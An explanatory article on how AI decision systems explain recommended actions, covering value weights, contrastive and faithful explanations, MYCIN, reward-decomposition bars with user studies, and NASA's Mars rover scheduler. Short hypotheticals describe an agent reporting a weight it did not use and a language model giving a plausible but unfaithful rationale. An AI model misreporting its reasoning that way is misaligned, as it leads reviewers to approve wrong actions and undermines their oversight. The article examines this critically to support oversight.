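# How AI decision systems explain their recommended actions: reasons, value weights and dependencies between decisions

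## What an explanation of a proposed action should contain

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders or editing files. Where a mistake would be serious, a company may let the agent propose an action and leave the decision to a reviewer, such as a manager or operator, who can approve, correct or reject it. The reviewer normally sees an explanation with the proposal. In some cases, such as a refusal of credit, the law may also entitle the person affected to an explanation. Researchers have worked on such explanations since the medical advice programs of the 1970s, and their methods now range from arithmetic on the agent's own scores to prose that a language model writes about itself.

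A small purchasing decision illustrates most of what a reviewer needs to know. An agent must buy a refrigerated consignment from supplier A or supplier B. It scores each supplier from 0 to 1 on cost, speed and reliability. Higher is better, so a high cost score means a low price. Each factor also has a value weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others.

| Factor | Weight | A's score | B's score | B's weighted lead |
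|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.12 |
| Reliability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.08 |
| Weighted total | | 0.67 | 0.72 | +0.05 |

The agent multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. A gets 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.67 and B gets 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.72, so the agent proposes B.

Decision analysts call this the additive value model. In the notation of Ouerdane (2026), the value of an option *a* is U(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*), where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the option's score on factor *i* and *w*ᵢ is that factor's weight. Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, proposed a general-purpose program, UTIL, to explain choices made with this model, and Ouerdane was still lecturing on the same problem in April 2026. Part of the model's appeal is that real decision makers prefer a very basic model with transparent results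 to an elaborate one that looks like a black box, according to *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015).

### Four things the reviewer needs

A reviewer who asks "Why B?" usually means "Why B and not A?" The answer, called a contrastive explanation, has to report how B differs from A, because B's speed score of 0.8 would be no reason to prefer it if A were just as fast. The last column of the table shows these differences. B loses 0.15 on cost but gains 0.12 on speed and 0.08 on reliability, which puts it 0.05 ahead. The reasons depend on which alternative B is compared with. If a third supplier matched B's speed and reliability but charged more, the reason for choosing B would be its lower price, even though price is its weak point against A.

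*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts explanations by the questions they answer, and groups "why not something else?" with "what if the information had been different?" The same arithmetic can answer both. Suppose a cost score of 1 stands for £10,000 and a score of 0 for £20,000, so that A has quoted £11,000 and B £14,000. Each extra £1,000 then takes 0.05 off a supplier's total. B leads by exactly 0.05, so it wins as long as its price stays below £15,000. Tests of newer agents also include both kinds of question. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), for example, has 41 questions about game-playing agents, including why an agent crafts a pickaxe instead of a sword.

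Three differences can still be hard to judge at once. The 2015 work on preference swaps replaces one large comparison with a chain of small ones, which is possible because the additive model lets people trade one pair of factors while the rest stay fixed. For the two suppliers, the chain has two steps. First, paying £2,400 more than A's price to get B's speed is an even trade under the agent's weights (0.12 lost, 0.12 gained). Second, the remaining £600 of B's higher price lowers the score by 0.03, while B's better reliability raises it by 0.08. A manager who thinks £2,400 is far too much for faster delivery can now say so without arguing about a formula.

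B's price is the negative factor in this decision, meaning a consideration that counted against the chosen action but that other factors outweighed. It is also the largest number in the last column. An explanation that mentioned only B's speed and reliability would be accurate, but the reviewer would not learn that the agent was proposing to spend an extra £3,000.

The value weights need reporting because the result can hang on them. Let *w* be the weight on cost, and split the remaining 1 − *w* between speed and reliability in the original 3 to 2 ratio. B's lead is then

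−0.3*w* + 0.4 × 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.4 × 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 − 0.7*w*,

which reaches zero at *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. (The 3 to 2 ratio happens not to matter here, because B leads by 0.4 on both of the other factors.) With a cost weight of 0.6, A wins by 0.716 to 0.696.

So a small error in a reported weight can lead a reviewer to approve the wrong option. Suppose company policy gives cost a weight of 0.6, but the agent used 0.5 and reported 0.6. The reviewer sees the company's priorities next to a recommendation for B and approves it, although those priorities favour A. Only someone who also had the scores and recalculated the totals would notice the error.

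The same sensitivity to weights appears in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's handbook for appraising spending, which scores four options on four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, the leading option beats the runner-up by 85 to 78.5. When the weights change to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, the runner-up moves ahead by 83 to 82.5.

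A weight also means little without the range it applies to. In the same supplement's example of a family buying a car, safety should hardly affect the choice if every car on the list is about equally safe, even if it sounds important enough to deserve a heavy weight. For this reason, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) tells British civil servants to ask how much it matters to go from the worst level on a factor's scale to the best, not how important the factor is in the abstract. This method is known as swing weighting. The purchasing agent could go wrong by widening its cost scale while keeping the cost weight at 0.5. If the scale ran from £10,000 to £30,000, A would score 0.95 and B 0.80. The same £3,000 difference would then count for half as much, and B's lead would grow from 0.05 to 0.125. The reviewer therefore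 needs to see which costs score 0 and 1, as well as the weight.

According to the guide, only differences between totals are meaningful because the zero point of each scale is arbitrary, so it would be a mistake to call B 7 per cent better than A. The guide also states that the additive model is valid only when the trade-off between any two factors does not depend on the level of a third. If a manager asked to trade price against speed replies "it depends how reliable they are" (a fast delivery date from an unreliable supplier may be worth very little), a weighted sum is probably the wrong model, and a breakdown of it will mislead.

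Finally, a full explanation should identify dependencies, cases where one decision requires, blocks or changes the value of another. The agent scored each supplier without considering other orders, but B's delivery would fill the warehouse's only cold-storage bay in the same week that a vaccine order needs it. Changing the three weights would not reveal this conflict, because all six scores describe only the purchase itself. B's lead is worth £1,000 of price, so A is the better choice if delaying the vaccines would cost the company more than that. If the explanation names the vaccine order, a reviewer can find out whether it could wait or be stored elsewhere.

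Software can handle simple dependencies of this kind. The Government Analysis Function describes optimisers that pick several options within a budget and follow rules such as "if this one is in, that one is out". It adds that no method represents every complex relation between options, and advises decision makers to discuss these relations in person.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation could have all four parts and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which correctly report what caused the decision, from plausible ones, which people often confuse with them and which readers find convincing whether or not they are faithful.

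Suppose the purchasing agent is a language model that picked B because B came first in the list, but explained the choice by writing that B was faster and more reliable. Both claims about B are true, so a reviewer who checks them will find no error. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation, "B came first in the list", would have been unconvincing but much more useful, because the reviewer would have rejected the proposal at once. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a bad decision that a faithful one could expose. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, as when a judge believes that an explanation shows how a program predicted that a defendant will reoffend.

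Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not test its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the system reached its decision would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that better performance by users does not show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words in a text that drove a model's answer. Its designer has made it highlight random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, even though the highlighting would have no connection to how the model decided.

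A better test is to change the factor that the explanation cites and see whether the decision changes. The purchasing sum passes because lowering B's reliability score from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces its total to 0.64, below A's. The test is less conclusive for language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that a model may give the same answer after someone has deleted all the evidence for it. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since each one simplifies the process it describes. They would ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

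How a system produces an explanation gives some idea of how far to trust it. The last column of the supplier table is a computed explanation, which a fixed method derives from the same weights and scores that the decision procedure used. If the agent actually decided by that sum, the column must match the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that people verify that a model decides as claimed, even when its designers call it interpretable. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the decision by a separate process, such as a program that has learned from human-written explanations to produce similar text. Such a program is good at producing reasons that sound human, but nothing in its training ties those reasons to the decision.

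A self-generated explanation is one that a language model writes about its own decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that these explanations are faithful, partly because the model writes them by the same process that produces its answers and has no access to a record of how it reached them. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision. They cite studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model was wrong. Value weights are particularly hard to report because a language model has no list of them to print, so researchers have to estimate them from its choices.

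*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides good evidence that models' explanations of their own decisions carry information about how they decide, so distrusting all such explanations would go too far. In the experiment it reports, one model tried to predict another's behaviour with and without the other's explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong. This evidence is less useful to a reviewer with a single proposal, who cannot tell whether its explanation is one of the informative ones.

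### True traces with missing reasons

Faithfulness is not quite enough either, as Stanford researchers found with MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. MYCIN used if-then rules that its builders had collected from medical experts, and each rule had a number for the strength of its conclusion. The program recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and doctors could inspect that record with two commands, WHY and HOW.

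Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a MYCIN session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. At a prompt about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints the rule it is working on: three facts about the organism are already established, and if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY prints the higher-level goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, showing how the program established a fact. MYCIN names the rule it used to establish one of the three facts and shows that the doctor supplied another in answer to question 11.

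These explanations are computed and faithful, but William Clancey found them inadequate when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982; journal article 1983) discusses a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print the rule and show where it had applied it, but it could not explain that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, because nobody had put that into the rule base. MYCIN could give correct advice without this information, but a doctor might need it because, as Clancey notes, experts can break a rule in an unusual case when they know what the rule is for. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. For example, it often considered one hypothesis before another simply because it tried its rules in numerical order.

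William Swartout made a similar objection in *XPLAIN* (1983), comparing such programs to a cook who can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His example was a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, one of them asked why it was temporarily reducing a dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could report that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because of high calcium, but it could not add that calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely.

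Swartout's remedy was to record the reasons while the program was being written. XPLAIN stored medical facts separately from general principles of treatment. One principle was to lower the dose if the patient has a condition that makes the drug's harmful effects worse. An automatic program writer used the facts and principles to build the dosing program step by step, recording which fact and which principle led to each step. When a user asked why the program asked for a potassium reading, XPLAIN could use that record to show the causal chain from low potassium to a disturbed heartbeat. The drawback was that somebody first had to write down all the facts and principles.

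The purchasing agent's weight of 0.5 on cost raises much the same problem as the reduction factor of 0.75. A faithful explanation will report it correctly, but the reviewer still won't know who chose it or whether it was meant for refrigerated goods. Clancey came to think that this kind of background has no final, objective version. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recommends recording what was wrong with the previous version of a rule, given how people had been using it. For a purchasing weight, that might be a note that the finance department raised it from 0.4 after two quarters over budget. A manager who knows that the budget has since recovered would then have reason to question the 0.5.

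## A game-playing agent that shows what it expects to gain and lose

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It gains or loses points for its actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn more points in the long run. Many such agents learn to estimate a Q-value for each available action, which is the total points expected after taking it, with later points counting for less. They then choose the action with the highest Q-value.

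A Q-value alone explains very little. If a racing agent swerves because swerving has a forecast of 72 and driving straight has 65, nobody can tell whether it wanted to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use this kind of case to introduce their remedy in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). The agent learns a separate forecast for each type of reward, such as progress and crashes, and adds them together:

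Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q*c*(*s*, *a*),

where *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and *c* runs over the reward types. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but a screen can now show each part of the total as a bar. This is a computed explanation, much like the weighted sum for the two suppliers, except that the agent has learned the numbers from experience.

### Comparing two actions

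In a simple war game, an agent controls a tank in the middle of a map. Each turn, it must attack an object in one of the four quadrants. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when it or its own side does. Suppose it can attack a large enemy fort or a small one, and its forecasts are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Reward type | Large fort | Small fort | Difference |
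|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fort destroyed | 110 | 80 | +30 |
| Enemy fort damaged | 60 | 35 | +25 |
| Friendly fort damaged | −10 | −14 | +4 |
| Friendly fort destroyed | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Town or city damaged | −20 | −12 | −8 |
| Town or city destroyed | −34 | −10 | −24 |
| Total | 91 | 69 | +22 |

The agent attacks the large fort. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation. For each reward type, the column gives Q*c*(*s*, *a*₁) − Q*c*(*s*, *a*₂), the forecast for the chosen action minus the forecast for the alternative. A positive difference is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it.

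Readers can follow six differences, but an agent that OpenAI built for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten reward types. For such cases, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a shorter explanation, the minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. The first is the smallest set of advantages whose total exceeds the total of all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 5 + 8 + 24 = 37. The largest advantage is only 30, but adding the next largest gives 55, so the first part consists of the points for destroying and damaging enemy forts.

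The second part shows why both advantages were necessary. Without the smaller one, only 30 points would remain. The fewest disadvantages that add up to more than 30 are the two for towns and cities (24 + 8 = 32). The short explanation is therefore that the agent expects to do more harm to enemy forts by attacking the large one, and that this outweighs the extra harm it expects to do to towns and cities.

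The explanation leaves out the increased risk of losing a friendly fort because it accounts for only 5 points. That is a small amount on the agent's scale, but a commander who would never knowingly risk a friendly fort would want to know about that risk, and might conclude that the designers had set the penalty too low.

Omitted disadvantages can also add up. Suppose an action has one advantage of 40 points and four disadvantages of 12, 9, 9 and 8. The first part of the explanation contains only the 40. Without it the action would have no advantages, so a single disadvantage is enough for the second part, and the rule picks the largest. The reader sees 40 against 12, which looks like a lead of 28 points, but the real lead is 2. A slight error in any of the forecasts could reverse the choice. Printing the total of the omitted disadvantages (26) next to the explanation would prevent this misunderstanding.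 Still, the definition improves on an earlier method that Juozapaitis and colleagues describe, which showed users no negative reasons.

### Forecasts that cannot all come true

The bars always add up to the number the agent used to choose its action, but how accurate they are as forecasts depends on how the agent learned them.

One established method, the hybrid reward architecture, trains each forecast as if its own reward type would control every later move. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in Cliffworld, a small grid with treasure, gold bars, cliffs and a monster. When the agent stood directly below the treasure, it should have moved up to collect it, which would have ended the game. Instead, it kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The forecast bars showed that the agent expected only treasure from moving up, but both treasure and gold from hitting the wall. Hitting the wall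 kept the game going, and the gold forecast assumed that the agent would later fetch the gold, which it never did. The bars faithfully explained the choice because the agent acted on those forecasts, even though the forecasts were wrong.

The solution was to base all the forecasts on the same future actions. After each move, the agent finds the next action with the highest total and updates every forecast on the assumption that it will take that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that forecasts learned this way converge on the correct values if the agent keeps a separate entry for every combination of situation and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, which larger problems need, but in Cliffworld the networks' forecasts came very close to the exact values.

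Bars can also expose problems that a single Q-value would probably hide, even in an agent that performs well. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the researchers had trained an agent that consistently landed safely. They expected the crash penalty to matter most near the landing pad, but the bars showed that "shaping rewards" drove almost every decision. These are extra points that designers add to speed up learning, such as points for flying slowly or getting closer to the pad. An agent that mostly pursues them could behave badly wherever they conflict with landing safely. In another agent, the researchers found large positive forecasts for penalties, which can only be negative, and traced the error to the software that adjusted the network.

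### What 124 people learned from the bars

Experts made those discoveries by examining their own agents. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. About four in five had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

All participants followed the same agent through 14 decisions in the tank game. Before each decision, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. The control group saw no explanation. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game map that most affected the agent's forecasts. A third group saw 24 reward bars, one for each of the six reward types in the table above for each of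 the four possible attacks. The fourth group saw both maps and bars.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, prefers to attack enemies over friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler insights and deducted some for misconceptions. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). The published variance figures imply a gap of about 23 points.

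Neither the bars nor the saliency maps alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. Across all participants, those who saw bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086). The bars probably help, but the experiment does not establish that they are enough on their own.

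The most interesting effect of the bars was on how people understood a flaw in the agent. The agent never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no other target, yet it often forecast heavy penalties for harming friendly units, even for actions that attacked an enemy. The cause was a training method called SARSA, which forecasts what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it does in training. During training, the agent made some of its moves at random to explore, starting at nine in ten and falling to one in ten. Some of these moves hit friendly units. The finished agent no longer moved at random, but its forecasts still included the penalties.

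Only eight participants noticed this mistaken expectation of harm, and all eight had seen the bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" if it met a map full of friendly forts. The participant who described the agent best also worked out that, because it expected so much future harm to its allies, it gave a positive value to its own destruction and attacked the largest, healthiest bases to take more damage.

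If the bars had no effect, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that all eight people who mentioned the flaw were in the two groups that saw the bars. This is good evidence that the bars helped people notice the flaw, although the researchers chose this observation from 18 categories after reading the answers. But the bars did not make the flaw obvious, since 54 of the 62 people who saw them did not mention it.

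### Predicting the next move

The bars were less useful for predicting what the agent would do, and nobody's predictions improved with practice. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly without any help. At three others, the control group did best and the people with both explanations did worst. For example, one member of the control group got the sixth decision right by reasoning that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while someone with both explanations tried to combine several factors from the maps and got it wrong.

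At the tenth decision, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the agent's own health was important to this decision. A saliency map could show how much the agent's forecasts depended on health, but the bars show only the expected outcomes.

The bars did help at the three decisions involving an enemy tank. Both groups with bars outperformed both groups without them at each one, and of the few people who correctly predicted the hardest, 68 per cent had seen bars. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map, but many participants expected it to protect a friendly city by attacking the tank that threatened it. None of the six reward types was for damaging or destroying a tank, and people who had seen the bars were more likely to realise that forts were worth more.

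However, people who saw bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both bars and maps ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The group with only bars also paid less attention to the game, referring to its current state in about 9 of their 14 predictions, compared with nearly 12 for the control group. A reviewer could likewise study an agent's forecasts so closely that they neglect the agent's situation.

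### Judging an agent's priorities

Later studies addressed the narrower question of whether people can tell which outcomes an agent gives the most weight. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities to drive on a simulated motorway or play Pacman. One driving agent, for example, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants (127 for driving and 159 for Pacman) watched short videos of an agent or saw still images with reward bars. For each pair of rewards, they said which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent.

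The bars led to significantly more correct answers in both games. People still struggled when two priorities were close. For the driver that slightly preferred speed to changing lanes, people who saw bars were right 44 or 55 per cent of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the moments to show them. Without bars, the figures were 18 and 26 per cent. In the driving study, people who saw bars were no more confident than the others.

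These results show that people can read an agent's priorities from the bars, but not that the forecasts were accurate. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with the hybrid reward architecture, the method that led the Cliffworld agent to move into a wall. Someone judging what an agent values can tolerate poor forecasts, as long as the agent acts on them. A reviewer deciding whether to approve an action also needs to know whether the predicted gains will occur.

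Showing what the alternative action would have led to can give people more information. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made videos that show the driving agent's actual path beside the path it would have followed after its second-best action. In their first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation, and in the second, 49 people tried all three.

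| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving only | 31% | not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Bars and video of the alternative | 64% | 63% |

Combining the bars and the video was clearly the most effective, perhaps because the bars show the agent's reasons and the video shows the consequences. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study didn't have this problem and its result was almost the same. Even so, 26 of the 49 participants liked the combination least, so a company that chose explanations by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily pick a less effective one.

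*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method that divides the forecast by time instead of by reward type. The method showed 100 participants how many points a Pacman agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. They had to decide whether the agent was trying to eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. They were right 34.9 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Most of that gain came from the agent trying to lose a life, which was easy to identify because only it expected negative points. Accuracy was higher, at 53 per cent, with videos of the agent in similar situations.

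People evidently learn little from a forecast in points when they cannot see what the points are for, so the labels on the reward bars are probably important. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. When they felt confident or very confident about an answer based on the 40-step forecast, they were right only about 37 per cent of the time. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) says that raw rewards and costs overwhelm people when an agent's behaviour is complex, and uses examples of behaviour instead.

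### Choosing the reward types

Even well-labelled bars show only the outcomes that the designer chose to separate. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the designer divides the reward into meaningful types before the agent starts learning. If the designer of a delivery robot combines fuel and tyre wear in one "running costs" reward, a manager who later asks about fuel must wait until someone separates the two and trains new forecasts.

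Language models may reduce this work. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses one to rewrite the code for an existing reward as several named components. But this can only separate things that the code already rewards or penalizes. If the robot loses no points for blocking a wheelchair ramp, no division of its reward will produce a bar for blocked ramps, and a reviewer could mistake the missing bar for a sign that the robot expects no such harm. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which components make sense to them, which could reveal such omissions before training.

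A bar's height also doesn't reliably show the agent's value weights. In the Pacman study, an ordinary pill was worth 1 point, a power pill 5 and the first ghost 20. An agent trained on these values still concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contained so many of them. Its bar for ordinary pills could be the tallest even though each pill was worth the least. To judge whether the agent's priorities are right, a reviewer would need the points for each item as well as the forecast total.

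Finally, the bars include the effects of later decisions without showing which decisions cause them. A large penalty for losing friendly forts might come from this attack, from the next one, or from a map the agent may never reach. The participant who guessed that the agent was trying to avoid a map full of friendly forts had to come up with that explanation without help from the bars. If a purchasing agent showed a bar labelled "future delays", a manager could see that buying from supplier B might cause trouble, but not that the trouble was a vaccine order needing the same cold-storage bay.

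## The Mars rover scheduler that names the constraints blocking an activity

Scheduling software can name the other decision, which the reward bars left out. NASA uses such software for Perseverance, a rover that landed on Mars in February 2021. A program on Earth called Copilot fits the team's planned activities into the rover's day. When an activity does not fit, a companion tool called Crosscheck shows which earlier activity blocks it and which constraints conflict.

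On most earlier rover missions, planners built each day's timetable by hand and left generous margins. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that activities on the previous rover, Curiosity, took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted. Automatic scheduling saves work, but planners who did not build the timetable may not know why a drilling session is missing from it.

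### How the scheduler fills a day

*COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes the web-based tool in which scientists and engineers across North America and Europe edit the same plan at the same time. They add activities, such as photographing a rock, and Copilot looks for a time for each one, subject to several kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Time window | The activity must happen between 10:00 and 12:00 |
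| Shared equipment | Two activities cannot use the robotic arm at once |
| Prerequisite | Pictures of a new site have to wait until the drive is over |
| State of the rover | The drill must be stowed |
| Radio contact | Some activities cannot run while the rover is talking to an orbiter |
| Energy | The battery must stay above a minimum charge |

Energy is the most awkward of these. The rover's power source runs constantly, but the rover uses more power awake than the source supplies, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps. Many activities also need warm motors or instruments, and heating takes longer when Mars is colder. Copilot adds the heating and waking periods itself, so a brief activity on a cold morning can use far more energy than the planner who requested it might expect.

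Copilot schedules activities one at a time, in order of priority. It places each activity at a time that satisfies the constraints and never moves or removes it later in the same run. Each placement therefore depends on all the earlier ones, which have already taken some of the time, equipment and energy.

Suppose a rock scan and a drilling session each need the arm for an hour. The scan can happen at any time between 9:00 and 14:00, but the drilling must happen between 9:00 and 10:00. If the scan comes first in the scheduling order, Copilot puts it at 9:00, because it uses the start of the window unless someone specifies a preferred time. The drilling then can't be scheduled, even though the scan could have waited an hour. If the drilling comes first in the scheduling order, both fit.

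A scheduler that could go back and move the scan would avoid this, but it would need more computing power. NASA designed the same scheduling method to run on the rover. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the scheduler's share of the rover's computer is several thousand times slower than a typical laptop. Copilot has plenty of computing power on Earth, but it follows the same rules so that the team can learn how the rover will behave.

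### Finding the activity in the way

Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the order at which Copilot would have failed to schedule the activity. Suppose Copilot considers 16 activities before a soil measurement and then fails to schedule the measurement. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with only some of those 16 ahead of the measurement.

| Activities considered first | Soil measurement | Where the conflict must start |
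|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fits | Between the 9th and the 16th |
| 12 | Fails | Between the 9th and the 12th |
| 10 | Fits | The 11th or the 12th |
| 11 | Fails | The 11th |

This is a binary search, which halves the number of activities that could be responsible with each run. It takes four runs here and would take about seven with a hundred earlier activities. The measurement fits after ten activities but not after eleven, so the eleventh conflicts directly with it. Changing the twelfth to sixteenth activities would not help yet, but one of them might also block the measurement once the planner has dealt with the eleventh. Crosscheck would then identify it on its next run.

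The search assumes that once the measurement has failed, adding more activities will not rescue it. This can be wrong. If the measurement requires a stowed drill and the fifth activity stows it, a test with only the first four activities would wrongly attribute the failure to the drill. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the test includes every earlier activity that could satisfy it. Shared heating might be another exception. Chien (2025) notes in *Trusted AI on Mars* that activities in the same heating zone can share the energy used to warm it. An extra activity could therefore sometimes reduce the energy a later one needs, and the search might then miss the earliest failure.

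### Finding the constraints that clash

A planner who knows which activity is in the way still needs to know what to do about it, so Crosscheck next works out when each constraint would allow the failed activity to run for its full duration. For example, a 30-minute activity that needs the arm and has a prerequisite ending at 10:45 can start only at or after 10:45, and only when the arm is free for the full 30 minutes.

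| Constraint | Times that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The activity's time window | 10:00–12:00 |
| The arm is free | 10:00–10:30 and 12:30–14:00 |
| The prerequisite is over | From 10:45 |

Crosscheck starts with each constraint alone, and each leaves at least 30 minutes. It then tries them in pairs:

- The time window and the arm leave 10:00–10:30.
- The time window and the prerequisite leave 10:45–12:00.
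- The arm and the prerequisite leave 12:30–14:00.

No time satisfies all three constraints, because the only slot that suits both the window and the arm ends 15 minutes before the prerequisite finishes. Checking the constraints two at a time would miss this conflict, since each pair leaves enough time.

The three constraints form a minimal conflicting set, meaning that they cannot all hold but any two can. The set is a good explanation because it contains nothing irrelevant and relaxing any one constraint far enough will solve the problem. The planner could extend the window to 13:00 and run the activity at 12:30. If the prerequisite ended by 10:00, the activity could start then. The planner could also move whatever uses the arm at 10:30, so that the arm is free from 10:45 to 11:15.

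A smaller change may not unblock the activity. Extending the window to 12:45 or ending the prerequisite at 10:15 leaves a gap of only 15 minutes. Crosscheck displays the allowed times for each constraint, so planners can work this out themselves. In 2020, Agrawal and colleagues still described explicit suggestions for changing the constraints as future work.

Crosscheck tests seven types of constraint in this way, which gives at most 127 combinations. The number roughly doubles with each added type, but the largest conflicting set that Agrawal and colleagues found in a realistic plan had three members. Crosscheck stops at the smallest size that produces a conflict and reports every set of that size. If two constraints clash, it does not look for a separate clash among three others, so a planner may fix one conflict and then find another.

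### Choosing which constraint to relax

Removing any one constraint in the set would in principle unblock the activity, but planners can change some constraints much more easily than others. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes an activity that could not run during a radio pass but whose time window fell during one. Science planners cannot realistically move the pass or change the rule about radio use, so they would change the window.

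In another example, a dependency required two activities to happen at the same time, but both needed the same equipment, so changing their times could not fix the problem. A planner would probably change or remove the dependency. The failed activity's time window also conflicted with the dependency, so the planner would have to widen that window too. If an activity fails because no earlier activity stows the drill, the remedy may be to add one that does.

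Some activities pass all these checks but fail at a second stage, when Copilot tries to add heating and waking periods. Each possible start time can fail for a different reason, such as too little energy at 10:00 and too much power in use at 11:00, and Crosscheck reports every reason.

An energy shortage often has no single cause, so Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a chosen time, with the largest user first. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, heating the driving motors and the arm accounts for more than nine-tenths of the listed energy. A planner might respond by moving the drive, even though it was not the last activity that Copilot placed. In 2020 the list had a flaw. It went back to the start of the plan even if the battery had since been full, so it could include energy use that had no effect on the shortage.

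### Feedback from planners and use on the mission

The science planners tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions while Agrawal and colleagues were developing it. They made plans, ran Copilot and diagnosed the failures. In most cases they could see what to change from the failure notes alone. People without a background in scheduling found some of the terms unfamiliar, and they had to know that Copilot works in priority order to understand everything on the screen. The developers expected new users to need further training.

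This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since it comes from the tool's developers and includes no figures or comparison group. Unlike the people who studied the tank-playing agent, the planners could partly test whether an explanation was faithful by changing the constraint that Crosscheck identified, rerunning Copilot and seeing whether the activity now fitted.

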